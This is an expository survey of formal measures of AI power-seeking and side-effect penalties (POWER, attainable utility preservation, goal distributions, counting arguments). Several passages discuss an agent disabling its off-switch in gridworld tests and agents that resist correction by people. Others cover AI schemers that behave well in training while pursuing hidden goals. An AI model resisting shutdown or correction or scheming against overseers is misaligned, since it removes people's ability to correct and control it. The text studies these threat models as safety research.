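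In a maze, the short-sighted agent had roughly equal POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. With a longer horizon, its position in the maze as a whole mattered more. Harris compares two junctions that each have three exits. The farthest cell is at least ten steps from the first junction and at most seven from the second. A far-sighted agent has more POWER at the second, and as γ rises, the highest values are concentrated around a few central cells. Harris suggests that this could lead several far-sighted agents to compete for the same places. The heat maps show relative values, however, and the absolute differences are small. At γ = 0.99, the bound on reversible moves limits the difference between neighboring cells to 0.01.

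These experiments all drew rewards uniformly and independently, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the goal distribution. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, leave other distributions to future work and note that real-world rewards are sparser and often follow power laws. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code as a toolkit called POWERplay, which other researchers can use to test other distributions.

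On the three-by-three grid with state-indicator goals, a goal cell d steps away contributes γ to the power d − 1, and the agent's own cell contributes 1. At γ = 0.9 with equal weights, POWER is 0.96 in the center, 0.92 on an edge and 0.89 in a corner, the same order that random rewards produce. If the goal in one corner gets more weight and the other goals share the rest evenly, the center still has the highest POWER until that corner has about 32% of the weight. After that, the two edge cells beside the corner have the highest POWER. The corner ties with them only when it has all the weight, because an agent beside the corner can reach it in one step and is closer on average to the other cells.

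Sparser rewards would mainly change how much POWER differs between the conditions. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise has a reward of 0. In the renovated room, condition A then has a POWER of about 0.030 and condition B about 0.020. This is roughly the three-to-two ratio given by state-indicator goals, because two outcomes rarely both have a reward of 1. If the chance is 90%, the values are 0.999 and 0.99, so a third outcome adds very little. Under a power law, large rewards are rare but not negligible, so the value of extra options falls more slowly. If the chance of a reward above x falls as 1/x², the best of n outcomes grows roughly with the square root of n. Quadrupling the number of options then roughly doubles their value, at least up to whatever maximum the designer sets to keep rewards bounded.

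Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. The agent representing a human first learned the best policy for each of its possible goals. After that, they froze those policies and trained a second agent, representing a powerful AI, to do as well as it could alongside the human. They calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 pairs of positions, using the frozen policies for the human because those policies were no longer optimal once the AI was present.

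Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though the agents could pass through each other. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). When both agents had identical goals, their POWER matched perfectly.

The negative correlations without blocking depend on an unusual feature of the goal distribution. A state in this maze is a pair of positions, and every pair gets its own random reward, so whenever the AI takes a step, the human faces a new set of rewards across the whole maze. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, two agents that can pass through each other would have had no effect on each other, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. The apparent competition between agents with unrelated goals therefore comes from making each agent's reward depend on the other's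 location.

Harris and simonsdsuo also tried forbidding the agents from sharing a cell. The correlation was then −0.45 at both horizons, a weaker negative correlation than before for the short-sighted agents and a stronger one for the far-sighted agents. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an effect that appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9. This trap would reduce the human's options under almost any distribution that includes goals outside the corridor. It is less clear whether the AI would also gain from it. If the AI's goals concerned only its own position, the main benefit would be keeping the human out of its way.

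### When the agent learns the goal late

POWER measures how well an agent would do if it knew its goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Turner and colleagues, shows when it makes sense to maximize POWER while the goal is still unknown. In the paper's setting, a person reveals the true goal at some later step t.

Until then, the agent's path can't depend on the true goal, so each state it visits is worth that state's average reward, R̄(s). From step t onward it pursues the true goal optimally, and the state it happens to be in is worth its average optimal value, V̄(s). The expected total is

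R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ).

Rearranging the definition of POWER gives V̄(s) = R̄(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s). Substituting this for the last term, and multiplying everything by 1 − γ, turns the total into

(1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ).

The theorem averages this expression over the possible values of t and over any randomness in where the agent goes. The agent must balance the reward it expects while waiting against its POWER when the news arrives.

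If the average reward R̄ is the same in every state, the bracketed term has the same value whatever the agent does, so the agent can only pursue POWER by positioning itself for later. This happens with independent random rewards, and with equally weighted state-indicator goals when every state is on the list. A designer who picks either distribution for convenience is therefore also assuming that no state is better than another in the meantime.

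The timing of the news also matters. If a designer knows only roughly when it will arrive, Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a fixed chance q that it arrives at each step, with q equal to 1 divided by the expected number of steps. An expected wait of ten steps gives q = 0.1. This assumption is practical because the agent's best action then depends only on its current state, not on how long it has waited.

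The weights follow from two probabilities. The agent is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − q)ⁱ, and in that case the average reward at step i counts. The news arrives exactly at step i with probability q(1 − q)ⁱ⁻¹, and in that case the average optimal value counts. Combining the two, each state after the first contributes

[(1 − q)γ]ⁱ × [R̄(sᵢ) + q/(1 − q) × V̄(sᵢ)].

The weight on future ability is q/(1 − q), which is 0.01 at q = 0.01, 0.11 at q = 0.1, and 1 at q = 0.5. The agent's future ability counts more when it expects the news sooner.

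A weight of 0.11 is larger than it looks, because average optimal value is a total over the entire future. Written with POWER, which is an average per step, the agent's score for a state is proportional to

R̄(s) + qγ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s).

At q = 0.1, the weight on POWER is 0.9 if γ = 0.9 and 9.9 if γ = 0.99. So a patient agent can have good reason to protect its options even when it expects a long wait.

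In the renovated room, suppose condition B yields an extra 0.1 in reward per step while the robot waits, and the robot must convert the room one step after the owner reveals the goal. Take q = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Under equally weighted state-indicator goals, condition A's advantage in POWER is 0.2. Multiplying by the weight of 0.9 gives 0.18, which exceeds 0.1, so the robot keeps the carpet. Under independent random rewards, the advantage is 1/12, which gives only 0.075, so the robot pulls the carpet up. Keeping the carpet is the better choice only if the owner is expected within about 7.5 steps under random rewards, or within 18 steps under state-indicator goals.

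The score can also be written as a penalty, similar to the impact penalties that designers use in practice. Turner and colleagues take the average reward and subtract q/(1 − q) times the amount by which the agent's average optimal value falls below what it would have been under a baseline, such as doing nothing. The choice of baseline doesn't affect behavior here. Its value at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score equally. The baseline matters only if a designer changes the form of the penalty, for example by penalizing gains in ability as well as losses.

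The theorem also assumes that the person can always communicate the goal to the agent. In the model, the person's chance of revealing the goal is the same whatever the agent does, and the person has no other influence on the environment. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent maximizing its own POWER might stop people from correcting it, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it. A better goal distribution wouldn't fix this by itself, because the problem comes from the assumption about communication.

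## Whether any goal distribution is neutral

Equally weighted state-indicator goals and independent random rewards both treat every outcome alike. The usual defense of such distributions is that the designer doesn't know what people will want. Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another should consider them equally likely. On this view, each state in the agent's model is one thing a person could want, so each should get the same weight.

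The first premise is exaggerated, since designers know a good deal about what people want. They know, for example, that hardly any homeowner wants a room full of wet cement. The last premise is easier to overlook. Applying the principle of indifference requires first dividing the future into possibilities, and in practice that division comes from the agent's sensors and software, which have little to do with what people want.

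### One workshop or four

In the renovated room, condition B overtook condition A on two measures once the designer counted the four workshop colors as separate outcomes. The robot picked the color in those examples, but it might instead have to use whichever paint the supplier delivers, with all four colors equally likely. Either way there are eight outcomes, and condition B can lead to five of them. Each cell below gives condition A's score first.

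| Measure | One kind of workshop | Robot picks the color | Chance picks the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on state-indicator goals | 3/5 vs. 2/5 | 3/8 vs. 5/8 | 3/8 vs. 2/8 |
| Independent random rewards | 0.75 vs. 0.67 | 0.75 vs. 0.83 | 0.75 vs. 0.64 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.58 vs. 1 | 1.58 vs. 2.32 | 1.58 vs. 1 |

On all three measures, B moves ahead if the robot controls the color and falls behind again if it doesn't. In the last column, each color goal succeeds a quarter of the time, so the four together add as much as one workshop did before. With random rewards, a workshop is now worth the average of four random numbers. If that average is y, the better of the workshop and the gym is worth (1 + y²)/2 on average. The mean of y² is 13/48, so B scores 61/96, or about 0.64. It scored 0.67 before the designer recorded the colors, so recording a detail that nobody controls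 lowered its score.

Splitting every outcome evenly doesn't fully solve the problem. If all five rooms come in four colors and the robot can choose, A leads to 12 outcomes and B to 8. State-indicator goals still give scores of 3/5 and 2/5. Under independent random rewards, however, the scores become 12/13 and 8/9, and A's lead shrinks from 0.083 to 0.034. If pulling up the carpet gained 0.05 in task reward, the robot would leave it in place when colors are ignored but pull it up when they are counted.

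Dividing one share of weight among the four colors restores the original ranking, but only because the designer has judged that people care much more about having a workshop than about its color. The designer can't derive that belief from not knowing what people want.

Mathematicians know this difficulty from Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* applies to AI goals. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on what is chosen uniformly. Choosing the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a point uniformly along a random radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle gives 1/4.

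The renovated room has a version of the paradox. A and B tie if quiet rooms (all of A's) and noisy rooms (all of B's) get equal weight. A wins if the five uses get equal weight. B wins if the eight states get equal weight and the robot picks the color.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the chord problem has a correct answer, 1/2, because the answer shouldn't change if someone moves the circle slightly or draws it larger. That argument relies on a symmetry in how the chords fall, and nobody has pointed out a comparable symmetry in how people come to want gyms and nurseries.

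### Counting options as a measure of freedom

Economists ran into the same question when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In the standard setup, which Ryan (2012) describes in *Freedom*, there is a finite set of options, a menu is any nonempty selection from it, and the aim is to rank menus by how much freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

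1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that a transitive ranking satisfies all three if and only if it ranks menus by their number of options. The renovated room shows how the proof works. By the first axiom, a bedroom alone ties with a gym alone. By the third, the tie remains when a study is added to both, so bedroom-and-study ties with gym-and-study. A study alone also ties with a workshop alone, so adding a gym to both makes gym-and-study tie with workshop-and-gym, which is condition B's menu. Bedroom-and-study therefore ties with B. By the second axiom, bedroom-and-nursery beats bedroom alone. Adding a study to both shows that condition A beats bedroom-and-study, and therefore beats B.

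The theorem has the same weakness as equal weights. A menu containing only a gym ties with one containing only a white workshop. If a blue workshop is added to both, the third axiom requires another tie, although most people would say that a gym and a workshop offer a wider choice than two workshops in different colors. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compared counting options with ranking menus by the range of their options. Ranking by range requires a measure of how different two options are, which someone again has to supply.

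Amartya Sen objected that options also differ in worth. He thought a choice among three terrible options gives a person less freedom than a choice among three wonderful ones. If damp has ruined every room that condition A can lead to, counting still puts A ahead by three to two. The objection already applies to the first axiom, under which a person whose only option is miserable is as free as one whose only option is delightful.

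Kreps started from the tastes a person might have later. The theorem concerns complete and transitive rankings of menus that meet two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any menu it contains. And if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, adding them must still be worth nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. A ranking meets these conditions exactly when some list of possible future tastes reproduces it through the formula

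value of a menu = Σ max uᵢ(x), summed over all tastes i,

where uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x under taste i and each maximum runs over the options in the menu. This has the same form as option value, with the probability of each taste already multiplied into uᵢ. A designer whose ranking meets the conditions has therefore implied a list of goals, with or without meaning to.

In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring freedom as the utility of a person's best option, averaged over the preferences they might turn out to have. This answers Sen's objection, because a damp room adds little under any ordinary preference. But the measure depends on a distribution over preferences, which counting options had seemed to avoid.

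The ranking of menus also reveals little about which tastes are on the list. Equally weighted state-indicator goals and independent random rewards both rank menus by number of options, so a designer who accepts Pattanaik and Xu's axioms could use either. Their rankings differ once outcomes are uncertain. For example, one menu might offer a sure bedroom or a sure gym, and another a sure bedroom or a coin flip between a study and a nursery. Both menus score 2/5 under state-indicator goals, but under independent random rewards the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.65. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, used a richer set of choices with uncertain outcomes to obtain the uniqueness that Kreps's theorem lacks. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead let the ranking of menus vary with outside information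 to recover a person's beliefs from their choices. Both approaches use extra observations to learn about tastes, rather than deriving tastes from ignorance.

### Random goals as a forecast

AI safety researchers also use the principle of indifference to predict what AI systems will want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources, and that a superintelligent AI could therefore threaten humanity almost whatever its goals were. Later writers had to choose a goal distribution to make "a wide range of goals" precise.

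Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score. The scores are independent, and their distributions are all symmetric around the same average. Under these assumptions, for any two actions with different expected consequences, the AI is equally likely to prefer either.

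The odds become uneven with three or more actions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose it can make a bedroom, a gym, or a workshop whose color is picked at random from four. The workshop's value is the average of four independent scores, one for each color, so it varies half as much as the value of a bedroom or a gym and is less likely to be the highest. The AI chooses the workshop 28% of the time and each of the other two 36% of the time.

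Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. If the AI sees a different prize each day for five days and may take only one, it takes the first only if it is the best of the five, so with random desires it waits four times out of five. A third bias is toward preserving the AI's present desires. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources and concludes that the biases support Bostrom only weakly.

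One of Gallow's examples distinguishes having more choices from staying alive. The AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an AI with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. This result depends on how finely the AI's desires distinguish between outcomes. Gallow lets the AI care about the route it took as well as whether it survived. If it cared only about being alive or dead, half of its possible desires would favor the safe option.

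Independence is the least plausible of Gallow's conditions, because it means that wanting a white workshop is no evidence of wanting a blue one. Gallow has replied to critics of the distribution by asking which one they would use instead, which is a fair question for anyone who still wants to say what "most" goals favor.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to avoid assuming independence, requiring only that outcomes be interchangeable, that no range of goals have zero probability, and that the agent almost surely not be indifferent among all outcomes. These conditions are closer to plain ignorance, but they leave many comparisons unsettled.

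Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options, each offering some control over five possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other four are equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one should take the first option, which guarantees success, while the second gives only a 6/7 chance. The second is better for an agent that likes only one outcome, because it raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/7. Both kinds of agent can come from distributions that treat all five outcomes alike. If rewards are independent and uniform, the second option has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.595 compared with 0.583. Treating outcomes alike therefore doesn't determine which option gives an agent more power, even if everyone agrees on the list of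 outcomes.

Some comparisons hold under all of Tarsney's distributions. If one position allows everything another allows and more, every goal can be achieved at least as well there, and a random agent is more likely to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival, since an agent that stays on could usually get the results of being switched off by doing nothing. Near-absolute power also beats almost any alternative. But most real choices trade some possibilities for others, as conditions A and B do. Tarsney expects the argument to predict little about agents in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power.

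Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the splitting problem to shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that most rearrangements of a reward function favor larger sets of options, and shutdown is usually a single state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favor going there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then engineers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that the states in Dreamland are so similar that a sensible agent would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply but points out that it gives up counting states.

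This objection is strong against the count but weaker against the claim that agents would avoid shutdown. An agent outside Dreamland can presumably count sheep too, so going in gives it nothing new, however many states Dreamland has. The objection therefore does not apply to Tarsney's argument about survival, unless the agent's goal concerns being in Dreamland or being switched off.

Thorstad also questions what a count of rearrangements could predict. Someone who can help an elderly woman across the street or rob her might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Robbery is the best choice in one of the two ways to arrange those values. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 added, a crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Nobody would conclude that the added options make the person more likely to commit a crime, because people don't get their values by rearranging numbers among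 outcomes.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a similar point about training. It responds to an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that AI systems might become schemers, which behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. According to the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well in training.

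Belrose and Pope test this reasoning on a case with a known answer. Four-digit addition has 100 million possible problems, and in their example, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of them. Of all the functions that answer those 992 correctly, almost none get even half of the remaining problems right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

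One reply is that engineers spent years developing methods that prevent this kind of failure, so their success doesn't show that the worry was unreasonable. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reject that version too, because researchers once had an equally loose reason to expect networks to fail on new problems.

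Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's defense of the principle of indifference, which limits it to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. Under this version, spreading probability evenly over an AI's goals would make sense if the goals explained its behavior. Belrose and Pope think an AI's "goals" are mostly a summary of behavior it has already learned, so even Huemer's version wouldn't justify an even spread over goals.

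In the readers' discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader defended counting more generally, arguing that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of the space of possible minds under almost any way of laying it out. The post's author replied that this counts ways of counting and has the same flaw. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. That seems about right, because a count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how goals arise, but a little knowledge of the process can outweigh it.

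Designers of option-preserving agents have a similar problem when they treat equal weights on goals as a belief about what people want. Homeowners' wishes come from their families, budgets and neighbors, which a designer can learn about.

### What the alternatives assume

A simplicity distribution gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, a goal whose shortest description takes L bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Splitting a goal by paint color can therefore leave its total weight unchanged. If describing a workshop takes two bits, a workshop gets weight 1/4. Specifying one of four colors takes two more bits, so each colored workshop gets 1/16, and the four together still get 1/4.

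The weights depend on the language, however. Here are three ways to encode the five rooms, with state-indicator goals.

| First distinction in the language | Bits for bedroom, study, nursery, workshop, gym | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or noisy | 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bed or no bed | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Gym or anything else | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

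A classic theorem limits the disagreement for general-purpose programming languages. A goal's shortest description in one language can be longer than its shortest description in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This limit helps when the descriptions are very long, but even a 20-bit translator allows a goal's weight to change by a factor of about a million. Belrose and Pope note that short descriptions indicate likely goals only if the language assigns short codes to likely things, and that choosing such a language requires knowing what is likely.

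A designer could instead avoid weights and prepare for the worst case. The robot would score each condition by how well the worst-off goal does there, then choose the condition with the highest score. In the renovated room, condition A makes a gym impossible and condition B makes a bedroom impossible, so both score 0. Burning down the room also scores 0, so this rule gives the robot no reason to prefer A or B to the fire.

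Minimax regret is more discriminating. A goal's regret is the best value the robot could have secured for it minus the value it did secure, and the rule minimizes the largest regret. A, B and the fire all have a maximum regret of 1, but the robot can do better by flipping a coin between A and B, which cuts the expected regret for every goal to 1/2. Splitting the workshop into four colors doesn't change this result, because the rule depends only on the size of the largest regret and not on how many goals share it. For the same reason, the rule gives A no extra weight for serving three goals when B serves only two.

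Minimax regret is very sensitive to the scale of the rewards and to the list of goals. If the workshop's reward triples, the robot should choose B three times out of four. If the list includes one owner who wants the room burned down, the robot should burn it down a third of the time, since that is the only way to keep every goal's expected regret to at most 2/3. With equal weights on the same six goals, the robot would choose condition A. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to keep absurd goals off the list, which takes the kind of judgment about people that the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

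A designer can also use a set of plausible distributions, rather than one or none, and choose the action whose minimum average score across the set is highest. Suppose the total weight on the workshop and gym is somewhere between 20% and 60%. Condition A then scores at least 0.4 and condition B at least 0.2, while the fire scores 0 under every distribution, so the robot keeps the carpet. But if the range is 40% to 80%, the robot pulls the carpet up. The designer no longer needs an exact weight but still has to choose the range.

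The simplest compromise is a mixture, which averages several goal distributions. Its main advantage is that a goal loses all protection only if every distribution in the mixture leaves it out. If one designer forgets the study and another gives it a weight of 1/5, an even mixture of their distributions gives it 1/10. The mixing weights can still decide the outcome. For example, equal weights on the five rooms put A ahead by 0.2, while a distribution with 70% of its weight on the workshop and gym puts B ahead by 0.4. If the two are mixed, the robot keeps the carpet only if the first makes up more than two-thirds of the mixture.

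Equal mixing weights don't guarantee equal influence either. In an environment with 1,000 outcomes, a state that leads to 300 of them has a higher average value than one that leads to 200. The difference is 0.1 under equally weighted state-indicator goals but less than 0.002 under independent random rewards, so in an even mixture the state-indicator goals have about 60 times as much influence on the choice. The designer could rescale the two distributions so that their typical differences match, but "typical" depends on which choices the robot will face. Records of what owners have asked for could help set both the scale and the mixing weights, but the designer would have to decide whose requests to include.

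## Penalties that protect randomly drawn goals

Even if no goal distribution is neutral, the choice might make little difference in practice. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) provides a test of this. The designer draws reward functions at random instead of trying to guess what people want, and penalizes the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue those functions. Turner and colleagues introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* and were surprised by how well random goals worked.

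### The penalty, term by term

The designer supplies a task reward R and an auxiliary set of other reward functions. For each auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ perfectly. One of its actions, written ∅, has to amount to doing nothing. The penalty for any other action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary set,

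and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. The formula measures the change for each goal before adding, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another, whereas it can when an agent tracks only its empowerment or its POWER. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how wrong the designer suspects the task reward is.

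Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of everything the agent could attain by doing nothing. This cancels any factor common to all the auxiliary rewards, but not a constant added to them. For example, adding 1 to rewards that lie between 0 and 1 leads to the same plans and the same penalty before division, but it increases the scale, so the agent becomes less cautious. The designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action instead.

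The renovated room shows how much the auxiliary set matters. Suppose the robot has one action to take before it converts the room. Doing nothing leaves condition A, with its three possible uses, and pulling up the carpet produces condition B, with its two. The robot could also set fire to the room, which leaves ashes as a sixth outcome. Averaged over each goal distribution and divided by the scale, the penalties are:

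| Auxiliary goals | Pull up the carpet | Set fire to the room |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted state-indicator goals | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Independent random rewards, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With state-indicator goals, doing nothing keeps three goals attainable, so the scale is 3. Pulling up the carpet makes those three unattainable and two others attainable, for a total of five changes. The fire makes the same three unattainable and only the ashes attainable, for a total of four, so the robot's penalty is smaller for setting the fire than for removing the carpet.

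With random rewards, the penalty for the carpet depends on the gap between the best of three random numbers and the best of two others. The average gap is twice the expected value of the larger of these two maxima, minus the expected value of each, or 2 × 5/6 − 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/4. Dividing by the scale of 3/4 gives 1/3. The same calculation for the fire gives a larger gap, 0.35, because one outcome is a poorer substitute for three than two outcomes are.

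Equal weights alone don't cause the preference for setting the fire. If the penalty counted only losses, pulling up the carpet and setting the fire would both have a penalty of 1 under state-indicator goals. Under random rewards, the fire would still have the higher penalty, at 0.40 compared with 0.22 for the carpet. The goal distribution also determines whether the robot does its job. If pulling up the carpet earns a task reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the robot pulls it up under random rewards but leaves it alone under state-indicator goals.

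### Why a random goal might protect the right one

AUP relies on the assumption that the optimal values of different goals rise and fall together, even when the goals seem unrelated. For example, Turner and colleagues point out that a person who has gone hiking can't get to the airport as quickly.

How closely the values move together depends on the action. Suppose an agent could settle in any of 100 states, and an irreversible action leaves only 40 of them. Under independent random rewards, 60% of goals lose their best state and none gains, so the values can only fall. Now suppose the action exchanges one group of 40 states for a different group of 40. Half of the goals gain and half lose, so knowing whether one goal gained doesn't help predict whether another did. Random goals should therefore work well for detecting actions that only remove options, but poorly for judging actions that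 replace some options with others.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each built around one possible side effect:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps.
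- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back on.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent can block it.

Completing the task earned a reward of 1. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a score that the agent couldn't see. In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then spent another 2,000 mostly following the penalized reward.

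They also changed AUP's design choices one at a time. The full version looks nine steps ahead and compares "act now, then wait" with "wait throughout". The other versions below change either that comparison or what counts as a deviation.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
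| AUP that compares one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP that compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All of the AUP versions used random goals of the same kind, so the goals can't explain why one passes where another fails. The version that compares with the starting state blocks the pallet because the pallet's ordinary movement counts as a change. The version that compares with never having acted rescues the vase but then puts it back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact. The version that penalizes only losses disables the off-switch because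 staying on counts as a gain.

Relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach, uses state-indicator goals. It also compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and it counts only losses. It failed in Correction and Offset, where AUP also failed when it used one or the other of those two choices. Turner and colleagues therefore expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and absolute values. If they are right, results in these worlds can't separate the effects of state-indicator goals from those of random rewards, although the room example shows that the two can lead to very different behavior.

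In Options, five auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence of correlation, because otherwise a designer would need an enormous number of random draws to get one that resembled "don't get the crate stuck". That seems right for the crate, since getting it stuck permanently removes possible arrangements of the world. But Options is also an easy test. At the discount factor they used, 0.996, each extra step reduces the agent's reward by only 0.4%, so a slight difference in penalty is enough to make it take the longer route.

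The horizon matters as well as the goals. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depend mainly on the cells nearest the agent, so ordinary walking counts as a large change. The agent needs more experience to learn the values accurately when the discount factor is very close to 1. It performed best in Options at about 0.996.

### Why shutdown registers for nearly every goal

In Correction, shutdown ends the episode and the agent can't collect any more reward, so every auxiliary value falls to zero. The agent can detect this drop without an auxiliary goal about off-switches. The result would be similar if shutdown were an ordinary state with its own random reward. If the agent could otherwise settle in any of 99 states, staying on would be worth 0.49 more per step on average.

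The penalty counts gains and losses alike. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, staying on is a large change, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone. The penalty also discourages the agent from turning itself off when doing nothing would leave it running, since that is a large change too.

A single-step comparison barely penalizes the agent for disabling its off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, while doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is 1 on a scale of 249, or about 0.4%, so the agent disables the switch. The full version instead assumes that the agent waits in both cases. After the wait, the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did not, so the comparison includes nearly all of the future reward.

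Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. The one-step version leaves the off switch alone only when λ exceeds 1, but then it won't finish any task that ends the episode. Finishing reduces all the auxiliary values to zero, just as shutdown does, so the penalty is the full λ and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is negative.

The penalty's sensitivity to shutdown depends on the auxiliary set. Suppose every auxiliary reward were given for an intact vase and continued after the robot was shut down. If nothing threatened the vase, these goals would be equally attainable with the robot on or off, so disabling the switch would incur no penalty. Random rewards avoid this because they depend on every detail of the state and because, in the gridworld, they stop when the agent is shut down.

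### One learned goal in a much larger world

A designer can't give each state its own random reward when there are billions of states, because the agent would never learn to pursue the resulting goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues therefore needed another source of random goals. They worked in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent earns a task reward for creating or removing cells of certain colors, which doesn't depend on green cells. Its side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

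The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the images it observed to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Theirs compressed the whole screen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to make this number large, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the penalty has no scale term and averages the changes over the auxiliary set.

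One comparison used a random projection, which multiplies each pixel of a shrunken screen image by a random weight and adds up the results. The side effects below are relative to those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, autoencoder | Side effects, random projection | Task reward, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 27.8% | Slightly reduced | Higher than without a penalty |
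| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% | About equal |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Slightly above 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 52% | 111% |

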